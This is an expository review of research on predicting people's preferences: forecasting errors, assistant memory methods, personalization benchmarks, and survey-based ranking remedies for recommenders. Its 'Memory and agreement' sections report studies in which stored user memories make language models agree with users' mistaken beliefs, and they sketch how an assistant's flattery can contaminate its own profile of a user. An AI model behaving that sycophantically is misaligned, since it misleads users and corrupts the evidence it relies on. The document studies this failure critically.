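People seem to do less well against models when they forecast their moods, as they did in Takano and Ehring's hour-long forecasts. The evidence is thin and inconsistent, though. Liepelt reports that her 30 students missed their later feelings by 12.1 points on average, on a 100-point scale, while the Kalman filter missed by 22.8:

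| Feelings | Students' average error | Filter's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Negative | 11.8 | 33.3 |

These averages are hard to reconcile with her regression, which showed no significant difference between the students and the filter. The filter may also have been a weak baseline, since Boerendonk found that a model predicting each feeling from the previous one did better on negative feelings in data from the same project. She did not compare that model with the students' own forecasts, so it is unclear from the two theses whether a good model would have been more accurate than the students.

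Outside observers often predict what a person will do more accurately than the person does. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), by the same three researchers as the MovieLens comparison, reviews research on these predictions. People underestimate how long their tasks will take and overestimate how often they will act generously. Observers who had information about someone's task gave longer estimates than the person did and drew more on past experience. Peers predicted students' exam scores more accurately than the students themselves did, because the peers gave more weight to past results and less to ambitions.

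Outsiders can be too optimistic as well. Chen and colleagues studied an online prediction market where people bet on whether others would achieve goals they had set themselves. Prices overstated how often they succeeded. The researchers say that the correction came late, and largely from the people who had set the goals.

A model using a user's viewing log could therefore be better than she is at predicting what she will watch but worse at predicting what she will like. Suppose she says she will watch a six-hour documentary about steelmaking this weekend and love it. If she abandoned her last five long documentaries in the first hour, the log gives good reason to doubt that she will finish this one. It gives less reason to doubt that she would enjoy it if she did, since she may have abandoned the others for reasons unrelated to enjoyment, such as her children waking up.

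### Language models

Nobody seems to have published a test of a 2026 language model against people's own forecasts of what they will like. Chen and colleagues used conventional collaborative filtering, and they suggest trying language models and other deep-learning recommenders next.

A language model could use information that their models lacked, such as a film's plot, its reviews and what the user has written about other films. This might help most with films that few people have rated, where collaborative filtering was weakest. But it wouldn't have the woman's reaction to the trailer unless she mentioned it. If she told an assistant that she couldn't stand the lead actor and expected to give the film two stars, the assistant could make a good prediction by repeating hers. It would have to predict the 2.5 to show that it had learned something she hadn't.

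The existing MovieLens data may no longer provide a fair test. Aridor and colleagues released the data in 2024, including members' rating histories, so a newer language model may have been trained on them. Researchers would need to collect new forecasts, along with ratings that people entered after the model's training ended. They would also need to have the model and the person predict ratings for the same films at the same time, without giving either one the other's predictions.

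## What language models learn from long conversation histories

An assistant can use what a user has told it only if it still has that information when she asks a later question. Suppose the concert-goer told her assistant in March that she expected a great night, complained two days later that the show had dragged, and now asks what to do on Saturday. Whether those remarks affect the answer depends on how the assistant stores their three years of conversation.

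### Four ways to use a long history

The simplest method is to put the whole conversation history into the model's context, the text it can read at once. This keeps everything, but the model has to find the relevant remarks, such as two about one concert, among hundreds of pages about recipes and spreadsheets.

Another method, retrieval, searches the record and gives the model only the passages that most resemble the question. A question about Saturday may retrieve her plans for other Saturdays but miss "it dragged", which mentions neither Saturdays nor plans.

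A third method is to have a model write a profile of the user and revise it after later conversations, roughly as the memory features in ChatGPT and Claude do. A profile is short, and the user can read it. But the model has to choose what to record before she asks her next question, so it may record that she loves live music and leave out the complaint.

The last method stores the history as numbers inside the model. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to compress a user's history into 16 lists of numbers, which the model processes before her question as if they were words. The lists change with the question, so the same history can supply different information for a question about food than for one about travel. The user can't read these lists as she could a written profile, so she can't check them for mistakes.

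### Testing a profile against the record

Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, developed a profile method called PREFINE for assistants that book things through other software. Suppose a man has booked a cheap restaurant, a free museum and a compact car, and now says "Book a flight" without naming a class. PREFINE works as follows:

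1. After each conversation, a language model reads the current profile, the conversation and the bookings, and proposes a hypothesis, such as "prefers inexpensive options".
2. A verifier, also a language model, compares the hypothesis with the whole record. It checks whether the evidence supports it, whether it is general enough to reuse, whether an assistant could act on it, and whether it holds over time.
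3. If the hypothesis fails, the verifier explains why and the first model revises it, up to five times.
4. An accepted hypothesis becomes the new profile. When the man asks for a flight, the assistant reads the profile alongside the options that the airline software accepts, and chooses economy.

Yoon and colleagues tested this on 4,695 requests from users they had assembled out of existing dialogue datasets. They scored the settings that each assistant filled in with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and wrong settings. These are the averages across five models, including GPT-5 (August 2025), for requests that gave no other clues:

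| What the model received | Right setting appears several times in the history | Appears once | Never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Retrieved passages | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
| Notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| Linked notes from A-MEM, a research system | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE's profile | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

The last column covers cases like the flight, where the model has to infer a general preference from other kinds of booking. PREFINE nearly doubled the score there, but it was still low. Retrieval did worse than using the whole record in every column, probably because a request for a flight doesn't resemble a conversation about a museum.

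The verifier accounts for most of PREFINE's advantage. In a separate comparison using three of the models, the whole record scored 29.7 and an unchecked hypothesis 21.5. Revising the hypothesis five times without a verifier lowered the score to 13.4, while revising it with one raised it to 57.9.

However, the verifier only compares the profile with what the user did. The correct answer in this test is the setting that fits most of the user's past bookings, so if he always books cheap hotels and hates them, PREFINE would get full marks for booking another cheap one. Like other methods that infer preferences from choices, it can't detect a mistake he makes every time.

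### Learning from corrections

Users also reveal preferences when they ask an assistant to change its reply. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, a paper from November, use these requests to adjust the model internally. As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called hidden states. The best-performing version of the method does the following:

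1. In each past conversation, it averages the hidden states across the model's first reply, and again across the final reply after the user has asked for changes.
2. It subtracts the first average from the second.
3. It averages these differences over all the user's conversations. Changes specific to one topic should mostly cancel out, leaving the changes she asks for repeatedly.
4. When she asks something new, it adds a fraction of the result to the hidden states while the model writes.

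In symbols,

*v* = (1/*S*) × Σ (*h*(final) − *h*(first))

new state = old state + *α* × *v*

Here *S* is the number of conversations and *α* sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for length and one for technical detail. If a user's requests changed them by (−3, +3), (−2, −1) and (−4, +1) in three conversations, the average change would be (−3, +1). The model would write shorter and slightly more technical replies for that user. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers without such clear meanings.

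Wang and colleagues tested the method on 40 simulated users, played by a language model working from public LinkedIn profiles. Each user had 60 conversations with Qwen3-8B, a small model from April 2025. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026), then read each profile and judged which replies on ten new topics that user would prefer. The method raised Qwen3-8B's Elo score from 1364 to 1605, which implies that the adjusted model would win about 80% of direct comparisons with the original. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, improved from 1342 to 1592.

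Much of this gain may come from learning changes that most of the simulated users wanted, rather than each user's own preferences. In a check on five users, an adjustment learned from the user's own conversations beat one learned from other people's by only 32 to 105 points, which implies a win rate of 55% to 65%. The direction of the adjustment did matter, since the judge rated the replies much worse when it was reversed.

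A request for a change shows which reply the user expects to prefer. If the concert-goer keeps telling her assistant to say less about logistics and more about the band, UPSHIFT would learn to leave out the poor view and the late train, which she forgets when she predicts a nine. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may favour flattery or unjustified confidence, and that a system should not always give them what they prefer.

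### Six weeks of real life

In *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on records of real people. Their November 2026 benchmark, JARVIS-Bench, covers 42 participants, most of them in the United States, who logged their meals, sleep, work, shopping and entertainment for 28 to 44 days. Each participant also answered 100 four-option multiple-choice questions about their preferences.

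The researchers had 54 models predict these answers from different amounts of information. The averages in the second and last rows below come from adding up the published scores:

| What the model received | Average of 54 models | GPT-6 Astra, the best model with the full log |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| First 14 days of the log | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Full log | 47.2% | 55.0% |
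| Full log and a personal profile | 50.7% | 58.9% |
| All of these and an "oracle" summary | 61.7% | 73.2% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The first two weeks of the log added 10.6 points to the average score, and the remaining two to four weeks added only 1.8. The strongest models gained about 4 points from the extra weeks, so they may make better use of a long log. Three models did worse with the full log, including GPT-5, which fell from 44.7% to 43.4%.

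With the full log alone, the average model scored 14.5 points lower than with the oracle summary, and GPT-6 Astra scored 18.2 points lower. But a language model wrote the summary from the participant's own survey answers, so although it doesn't name any question or option, it may contain information that was never in the log. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap comes from models misreading the log and how much from information missing from it.

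The logs are also only partly real. People's records of their lives have gaps, so the researchers had a language model write about half of the roughly 440 events per person. The model used the summary of the person's survey answers and planted indirect clues to about 20 of those answers. Participants checked a sample of the invented events, and the researchers kept only the participants who agreed that the result was a plausible account of part of their lives.

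To find out how much the invented events mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them and tested four models again:

| Model | No log | Real events only | Real and invented events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 32.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the invented events make existing evidence denser but don't create new evidence. But more than half of the three better models' improvement came from the invented events, and real events lowered the smallest model's score. The small gain from the later weeks may therefore have more to do with where the clues were than with how quickly a month of someone's life becomes repetitive.

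Models benefited most from history that was relevant to the question. Removing entertainment from the log lowered the scores of three sizes of GPT-5 by an average of 12.8 points on questions about leisure. Removing sleep and waking times lowered scores on questions about daily routine by less than a point, perhaps because other events already showed when people got up. Questions that combined several parts of life were the hardest, and even with the oracle summary the best score on them was 67.1%.

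### When extra history gets in the way

Other benchmarks lengthen a history with conversations unrelated to the question. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, March 2026) introduced one called RealPref. A language model generated 100 users with 13 preferences each, then wrote conversations that revealed ten of each user's preferences. Some users stated a preference outright, while others hinted at it or described good and bad experiences over several conversations. The other three preferences tested whether models could generalise, for example by inferring that someone who buys natural cosmetics also prefers natural cleaning products.

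The researchers hid these clues in histories ranging from about 2,000 to 247,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, and had Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) score the answers. Models followed preferences less well as the histories grew longer and the clues became less direct, and did even worse when they had to infer the preference. They also did worse when the extra conversations came between the clue and the question, even if the total length stayed the same.

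Reminding the model to consider the user's preferences often helped. Retrieval helped most with the longest histories. It did badly in PREFINE, but the tests differ. RealPref's questions usually concern the same subject as the clue, so a search can find it, whereas in PREFINE a search for flights won't necessarily turn up a clue about a free museum.

PersonaMem, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a model can track preferences that change over many conversations. Ke and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B, a model from September 2024, scored 34.4% when it read a whole history of 32,000 tokens and 25.1% when the history was 128,000 tokens. Retrieving passages raised these scores to 48.7% and 38.9%, so the score still fell by almost ten points with the longer history. The model is old and small by the standards of late 2026, so its scores are weak evidence of what current assistants can do.

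These results and those from JARVIS-Bench suggest that the value of a longer history depends on what the added material contains. Most models improved slightly when given more weeks of relevant behaviour, but adding unrelated conversation made existing clues harder to find.

### What counts as the right answer

In RealPref and PersonaMem, the right answer is a preference that someone wrote for an invented user. If the script includes a dislike of spicy food, a model gets full marks for remembering it. The user has no real tastes, so the script can't be wrong about what he would enjoy.

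JARVIS-Bench uses real people, but it still treats what they said about themselves as the right answers. Zhang and colleagues write that participants would score 100% by definition, and explain that they didn't test outside observers because "a stranger cannot know a person's implicit preferences better than the person does". That assumes an answer to the question of whether a model could learn something about a user that she hasn't learned herself. Participants might not score 100% if they retook the survey, since people don't always give the same answer twice, as MovieLens members' repeated ratings showed.

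Suppose the concert-goer took the survey and chose a concert over a film at home, although she enjoys the film more. A model that had read her complaints after thirty-six concerts might correctly predict that she would enjoy the film more, and the benchmark would mark it wrong. If she made such mistakes on 10 of the 100 questions, a model that correctly predicted what she would enjoy every time would score 90%, while a model that repeated all her mistakes would score 100%. Because the instructions ask models to predict survey answers, even a model that could identify her mistakes would score highest by repeating them.

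A high score on these tests is still useful, because an assistant has to remember that someone is vegetarian or prefers short answers, and people are usually reliable about such things. But a model can score well by repeating what users say, so a high score isn't evidence that it has corrected their forecasts of their own preferences.

JARVIS-Bench has a smaller test that comes closer to experienced liking. Participants recorded their moods during some events, and ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-5 families guessed whether each mood was positive, negative or mixed. GPT-5 did best, getting 69.9% of 123 events right when it read descriptions of them. Since 78 of the moods were positive, a model that always guessed "positive" would have scored 63.4%. The models saw what happened at each event before they guessed, which someone deciding whether to go can't do.

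### Memory and agreement

Several studies have found that remembering what users say can also increase an assistant's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users too readily.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, about 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's conversations, and with a short profile drawn from them:

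| Model (all from 2025) | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with conversations, in percentage points | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles had a larger effect than the conversations in three of the models, although they contained less information. Each profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain part of the difference. Gemini and Llama also became more agreeable after reading unrelated conversations with no information about the student, so some of the effect may come from a long history of any kind. GPT-5.1's results show that memory doesn't make every model more agreeable.

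To look for the cause, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, then asked the model a related question. They counted a response as sycophantic if the model chose the user's wrong answer to a question that it gets right on its own. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 did this on 5.7% of moral questions when it could read the earlier conversation, and on 41.2% when it had only Mem0's notes. On scientific and medical questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

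The notes seem to cause the problem by keeping the user's belief and dropping the assistant's objection. In another comparison, Mem0's rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). If the user then admitted the mistake, the rate fell to 6.9%. Replacing the notes with summaries of both sides of the conversation reduced the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, even though the summaries were about as short as the notes.

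Stored beliefs also helped when they were right. When a model had answered a moral question wrongly on its own and the user's recorded belief was correct, the memory system Mem0 led it to the right answer about 87% of the time. The model gives the user's view a lot of weight whether or not it is correct, which is harmful when she is mistaken about what she will enjoy.

*PersistBench* (February 2026) reports even higher rates. When memory contained a relevant user belief, models gave sycophantic answers to 98.6% of financial questions on average and 96.1% of questions about identity. Turning memory off reduced these failures substantially. Because the benchmark was built to provoke this failure, its rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use, but the comparison with memory turned off supports the other two studies.

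### How agreement contaminates the evidence

An assistant's agreeableness also affects what it learns next. *MemSyco-Bench* (July 2026) describes how a belief, preference or decision from one conversation can resurface in a later task. Suppose the concert-goer's profile records that she loves live music. When she asks what to do on Saturday, the assistant recommends a concert and tells her she will have a wonderful time. If she later says the show dragged, the assistant agrees and says the view must have spoiled it. She accepts the excuse, and the assistant adds a note that she loves live music but needs a better seat.

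Her disappointment was evidence against the first note, but the profile now seems to support it. The assistant's encouragement may also raise her next forecast. If the assistant predicts that she will love the evening and later asks her to rate it, the prediction may influence her answer, as the displayed ratings did in the recommender experiments.

The error grows if the assistant counts her agreement as new information. Suppose it starts with even odds that she enjoys concerts more than films. She then says she loves concerts, which she is twice as likely to say if she does prefer them. The assistant should now be 67% sure. In five later conversations, it mentions that she loves concerts, and she agrees each time. If it treats each agreement as independent evidence, the odds rise to 2⁶, or 64 to 1, and it becomes 98% sure. But if she would have agreed whether or not she preferred concerts,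 it learned nothing from her agreement and should still be 67% sure.

The studies of memory and sycophancy measured how stored information changes an assistant's answer but did not follow users through repeated rounds, so the rest of this loop is an inference. Bensal and colleagues did find one way an assistant's words can be recorded as the user's. They relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would store the assistant's objections too. Sycophancy fell to 20.3%, but the notes often attributed both the mistake and the correction to the user. A profile could similarly record that a user prefers seated venues when the assistant suggested them and she only said "maybe".

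## Ways to collect better evidence about preferences

Designers may do better to change what goes into a record than to lengthen it, because a longer record does not help if it only adds more of the same misleading evidence. Hogarth and colleagues suggest creating kind environments deliberately. In their experiments, people watched a series of outcomes from a chance process before estimating probabilities, and were then quite accurate on problems that people typically get wrong.

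A ticketing app could borrow this idea by showing the concert-goer her ratings of ten past concerts, picked at random, before she buys another ticket. Most apps would first have to start asking users for those ratings.

### Ask for a forecast, then show it again

The app could ask her how much she expects to enjoy a concert when she buys the ticket, ask how much she enjoyed it on the way home, and then show her both numbers. She would no longer have to remember her forecast to notice that it was wrong. In the jellybean experiment, students corrected more of their error if they saw their old forecasts than if they didn't.

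The app could also use these pairs to correct her next forecast. Suppose she answers both questions for only one concert in five, which gives seven pairs from thirty-six concerts. If her forecasts are 3.5 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average is about 0.6. Seven pairs are enough to show that she usually rates a concert five or six after forecasting a nine, but too few to show whether she overestimates jazz concerts by half a point more than folk concerts.

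She should enter her rating before the app shows her the old forecast. If she saw the forecast first, and it influenced her as strongly as displayed predictions influenced people's ratings of jokes, she would enter 6.7 instead of 5.5, which would hide about a third of her error.

The main drawback of asking the concert-goer for forecasts is that it takes her attention. MovieLens members ignored nearly all requests for forecasts, though the few they gave improved the best model's predictions. Chen and colleagues recommend asking about the particular items someone is choosing between, to get the most from each question. Even with the record in front of her, the concert-goer might find a separate excuse for every disappointing evening.

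### Ask straight away, and again later

Asking a user to rate a concert on her way home records her 5.5 before she starts to remember the concert as an 8. If the app asks again four months later, it should store the two ratings separately, since their average describes neither. The 5.5 is better evidence of how much she will enjoy the next concert, while the 8 may better predict whether she buys a ticket. The later rating isn't simply a mistake, because she may have spent four months enjoying the memory.

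Large platforms already ask people immediately after they see something. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, compare three survey questions that Meta put to users of a video feed in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. The questions appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones that people had skipped:

| Question | Accuracy in predicting who returned the next day |
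|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% |
| Did the video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| Was it worth your time? | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a clear difference. But the concert-goer would correctly answer "very likely" after every dull concert. Asking whether the evening was worth her time comes much closer to revealing her mistake, but a company that chose its question by how well it predicted return visits would drop this one.

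When Meta's rankings used predicted answers to the question about returning, sessions per user rose 0.03% over 14 days, and "not interested" responses fell 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a test this short can't establish whether users benefit in the long run.

### Predict the answers people don't give

Since few people answer surveys, platforms use the answers they get to predict the rest. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how this works for short videos on Facebook:

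1. Each day, the app picks some viewing sessions at random and asks people how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5.
2. Meta weights the answers to correct for differences between the people who respond and those who don't.
3. A small model learns to predict favourable answers. Its inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions of what each user will do.
4. The ranking system then moves videos up if the model predicts a favourable answer and down if it predicts an unfavourable one.

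When Meta's earlier rules flagged an interest, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings increased by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Engagement also rose by 5.2%.

Predictions like these can still be crude. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop where five of seven platforms said they used surveys about individual items. One reported that its predicted answers typically correlated at only about 0.2 with people's real answers. If predicted and real answers both follow a bell curve, such a model would put two random videos in the right order about 56% of the time. Some of the error comes from noise in people's answers. Even a small improvement can matter when it applies to every video in a feed.

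Higher ratings for individual videos also don't necessarily make people happier with the platform. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking rarely affect overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect.

### Ask what people would ideally choose

A user can enjoy something and still wish she spent her time on something else. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a recommender serves such wishes. The researchers first showed 898 people posts linking to news articles and asked how much they "actually" wanted to read each article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained separate models to predict the two answers.

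They then recruited 6,488 new people, who said how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. The models used these answers to predict which of ten other articles each person would actually most want to read, and which they would ideally most want to read. Each person received the "actual" recommendation, the "ideal" one or a random article. Everyone had to read the article they were given, even if they had said they would rather have a random one.

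The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models chose different articles. Apart from the percentages and prices, the answers are on a seven-point scale:

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
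| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People enjoyed the ideal model's recommendations less but felt better off for having read them. That model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for instance, while the actual model was more likely to recommend an article about a celebrity paternity scandal. Asking people about their ideals therefore seems useful if the aim is to serve their considered preferences, but it would be a poor way to increase their enjoyment. The study measured whether people felt better off after one article, not whether the finance tips improved their finances.

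The difference would probably be smaller in an ordinary feed, because the researchers chose the ten articles partly for how much people's actual and ideal wishes differed. Better models might increase the difference. The article a model ranked first was among the person's real top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance.

A platform could use this method without asking every user about their ideals, since the researchers asked only the original 898 people. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests other ways to move recommendations from what people want towards what they think they should choose. A system could look at behaviour over a longer period, or learn from users who are happier or make better decisions.

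The length of a test can change its result. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A short test would have favoured the tabloid videos. But a longer test would not reveal the concert-goer's mistake, since she has kept buying tickets for three years.

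### Rank by what people say they want to see

A platform can ask people which posts they want in their feed instead of asking about their ideals. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. Each person judged the first ten tweets from the platform's algorithm and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18.

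The researchers then simulated a feed based on these answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets, than the feed chosen by the platform's algorithm.

However, almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The feed included fewer tweets from political opponents, but the share of tweets attacking those opponents stayed about the same.

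This finding differs from the Facebook audit that Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite, in which people valued posts by friends of another race or religion as much as posts by friends from their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may avoid political opponents deliberately as well as by reflex. If so, a system that served their considered preferences could make their feeds more one-sided.

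A small change to how the system breaks ties reduced this side effect. Suppose a user says yes to 14 tweets but the feed holds only ten. If the system drops hostile tweets first instead of choosing at random, the feed contains far less hostility without showing more tweets from the user's own side. The designers would be making a choice the user didn't ask for, but only between tweets she rated equally.

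Milli and colleagues had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, and the platform's algorithm had picked half of them. A larger pool might contain civil posts that people would welcome from opponents. Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have enjoyed it or kept reading it.

A platform might also get closer to people's stated values by changing how much weight it gives to the actions it already records. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American X users said they held with those expressed in posts. Posts from accounts the users followed fitted their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the correlation with what the algorithm promoted was −0.15.

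People's likes and reposts fitted their values much better than their replies did, perhaps because they often reply to argue. Yet X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Reducing that weight would require no extra effort from users. However, the evidence on replies is limited, as it comes from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Epstein and colleagues also caution that they haven't shown replies cause the mismatch.

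### Let people correct their profile

Users can easily spot some errors. The father whose music account contains only his daughter's bedtime songs could tell the app to ignore them, and the listener who no longer drives to work could delete "driving music". Lazar and colleagues argue that recommenders built on language models should keep a description of each user's preferences that the user can inspect and correct.

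Instagram introduced a feature of this kind for Reels in December 2025. *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) says people can add or remove the interests Instagram lists for them. Meta's *User Control* describes this feature and a related one called "Dear Algo" as ways to ask for more or less of a topic. ChatGPT and Claude likewise let users read and correct what the assistants have stored in memory.

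Correcting the profile doesn't guarantee better recommendations. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added snowboarding to the list and the feed adjusted surprisingly quickly, but the system labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a worse case from a 2023 report on Facebook, where a user with health anxiety kept seeing distressing medical posts after repeatedly asking for less of them.

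According to Cunningham and colleagues, few people use such controls, but their requests agree well with survey answers and measures of quality. The requests can also reveal preferences that clicks don't. Meta found, for example, that people sometimes like a Facebook post and then ask to see less of that kind of content.

A user can't correct a mistake in her profile if she believes it too. The concert-goer would read "loves live music" in her profile and leave it there. She might reconsider if the profile also showed the evidence, such as "You said you love live music. You rated most of your last twelve concerts a five or a six." This would combine an editable profile with the record of forecasts and ratings.

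### Show a risky choice beside a safe one

Asking a user about past experiences cannot reveal how much she would like things she has never come across. An app can show her random items to find out, but if it can show only one item at a time, each random item replaces one she would probably have liked. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) use a mathematical model to show why the user loses less when an app can display two items at once.

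Popular items in the model have an average value of 1 to everyone. Niche items have a high value to a small fraction of users, *p*, and a negative value to everyone else:

*niche value* = (1 − *p*)/*p* for fans, and −1 for other users

If one person in 100 is a fan of a niche item, the item is worth 99 to that fan but zero on average across all users, so the popular items look better. On each visit, these values vary slightly at random, and the user either takes the better of the two items or does something else worth 0 on average.

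A user shown two popular items picks one of them on 84% of visits. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, a user who isn't a fan of it picks an item on only 76% of visits. Besbes and colleagues prove that showing only popular items maximises engagement when fans of the niche item are rare enough, but the platform then never finds those fans.

The alternative begins by showing one popular item and one niche item. If the user takes the niche item, the platform keeps offering that kind. If she doesn't, it goes back to showing two popular items. When fans of the niche kind are extremely rare, a user who isn't a fan sees the mixed pair for only about 1.1 visits on average.

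The cost depends on how much the platform values future visits. In this table, a weight of 0.99 means that each visit counts for 1% less than the one before it:

| Weight on the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in average value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

Engagement misses most of the benefit because it measures whether a user picks something, not how much she values it. When one person in 100 is a fan of the niche items, identifying her raises her chance of picking an item only from 84% to almost 100%, but raises the value of her visit from about 2 to 99. The other 99 users don't benefit and lose a little value during the experiment. The large average improvement therefore depends on assuming that a few people would value the niche items very highly.

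Besbes and colleagues also simulated a platform that isn't given these values in advance. It shows mixed pairs for a fixed number of visits, then offers only the kind the user chose more often. The results were similar when fans were rare and the platform gave weight to future visits. A real catalogue might have thousands of niches, though, and the researchers leave that case for later work.

The model also assumes that people choose what they will like best. A fan recognises the niche item as soon as she sees it, whereas the woman who expects to prefer the crime drama would keep ignoring the documentary beside it. Showing both options therefore helps people who haven't come across something they would like, but not those who wrongly expect to dislike it.

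### Objections to asking people

Most people ignore survey questions, so a platform will never have direct answers about most of what they watch or buy. But even a small sample of answers can reveal large errors. Seven pairs of forecasts and ratings would reveal the concert-goer's error, just as a tiny random sample could match the accuracy of the huge vaccine survey of Facebook users. The app would still need her log and other people's ratings to make finer distinctions, such as which of two similar bands she would prefer.

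The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform sends the same number of questions to heavy and light users. Heavy users answer 4% of them and give an average rating of 4, while light users answer 1% and give an average of 3. The average of all answers is 3.8, but weighting the two groups equally gives 3.5. Bakhshi and colleagues correct for this using people's age, region, activity and time on the platform.

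The weighting correction fails if the light users who answer are mostly those who enjoyed the video. To check for this, a platform could pay a few hundred randomly chosen people enough that nearly all of them respond, then compare their answers with the weighted answers.

Another worry is that people's stated ideals may describe who they would like to be instead of what would suit them. The best evidence against this comes from people in the study by Khambatta and colleagues who turned down the recommended article but had to read it anyway. Ideal articles made people feel better off than other articles did, and this advantage did not clearly depend on whether people had chosen to read them. Among people who had turned down the recommendation, those who read an ideal article were also more willing to read similar ones in future. These are still self-reports, and someone who wants to seem serious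 may call any serious article time well spent. A platform should also check whether people keep reading such articles after a few months.

Finally, the wording of a question can affect the answer. Asking what someone would "ideally" read encourages a more respectable choice than asking what she wants to read now. No wording is neutral, but a platform can assign different wordings at random and measure how the answers differ. It can also leave some people out of the survey and compare the two groups' later behavior to see whether answering questions changes it. Clicks are biased too, and a platform can't correct those biases by rewording a question.

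### Which remedy fits which mismatch

The first five rows of this table follow Hogarth and colleagues' wicked cases, with Case C split in two. In the last three rows, the system has plenty of evidence, but it is about the wrong kind of preference.

| Mismatch | Example | Remedy | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log lacks some items (Case C) | An app never shows a listener any opera | Show niche items beside popular ones, or some items at random | He sees the opera but won't try it |
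| The survey lacks some people (Case C) | Light users rarely answer | Ask at random and give more weight to groups that rarely answer | People who answer differ in ways the platform doesn't record |
| Old evidence no longer applies (Case D) | A listener stops driving to work | Let him correct his profile | He never opens it, or the system ignores the change |
| The system affects the outcome (Case E) | A high predicted rating raises the user's own | Hide predictions until she has rated the item, and compare her with users who get random items | The system has already changed her taste |
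| The evidence is irrelevant (Case F) | A father's account contains only bedtime songs | Let him exclude them | He doesn't notice they are affecting his recommendations |
| Choices reflect mistaken forecasts | The concert-goer expects nines and enjoys fives | Ask for a forecast and a rating, then show her both | She explains away each error |
| Memories replace experiences | She remembers a 5.5 as an 8 | Ask on the way home and again months later, and store both answers | She skips the first question |
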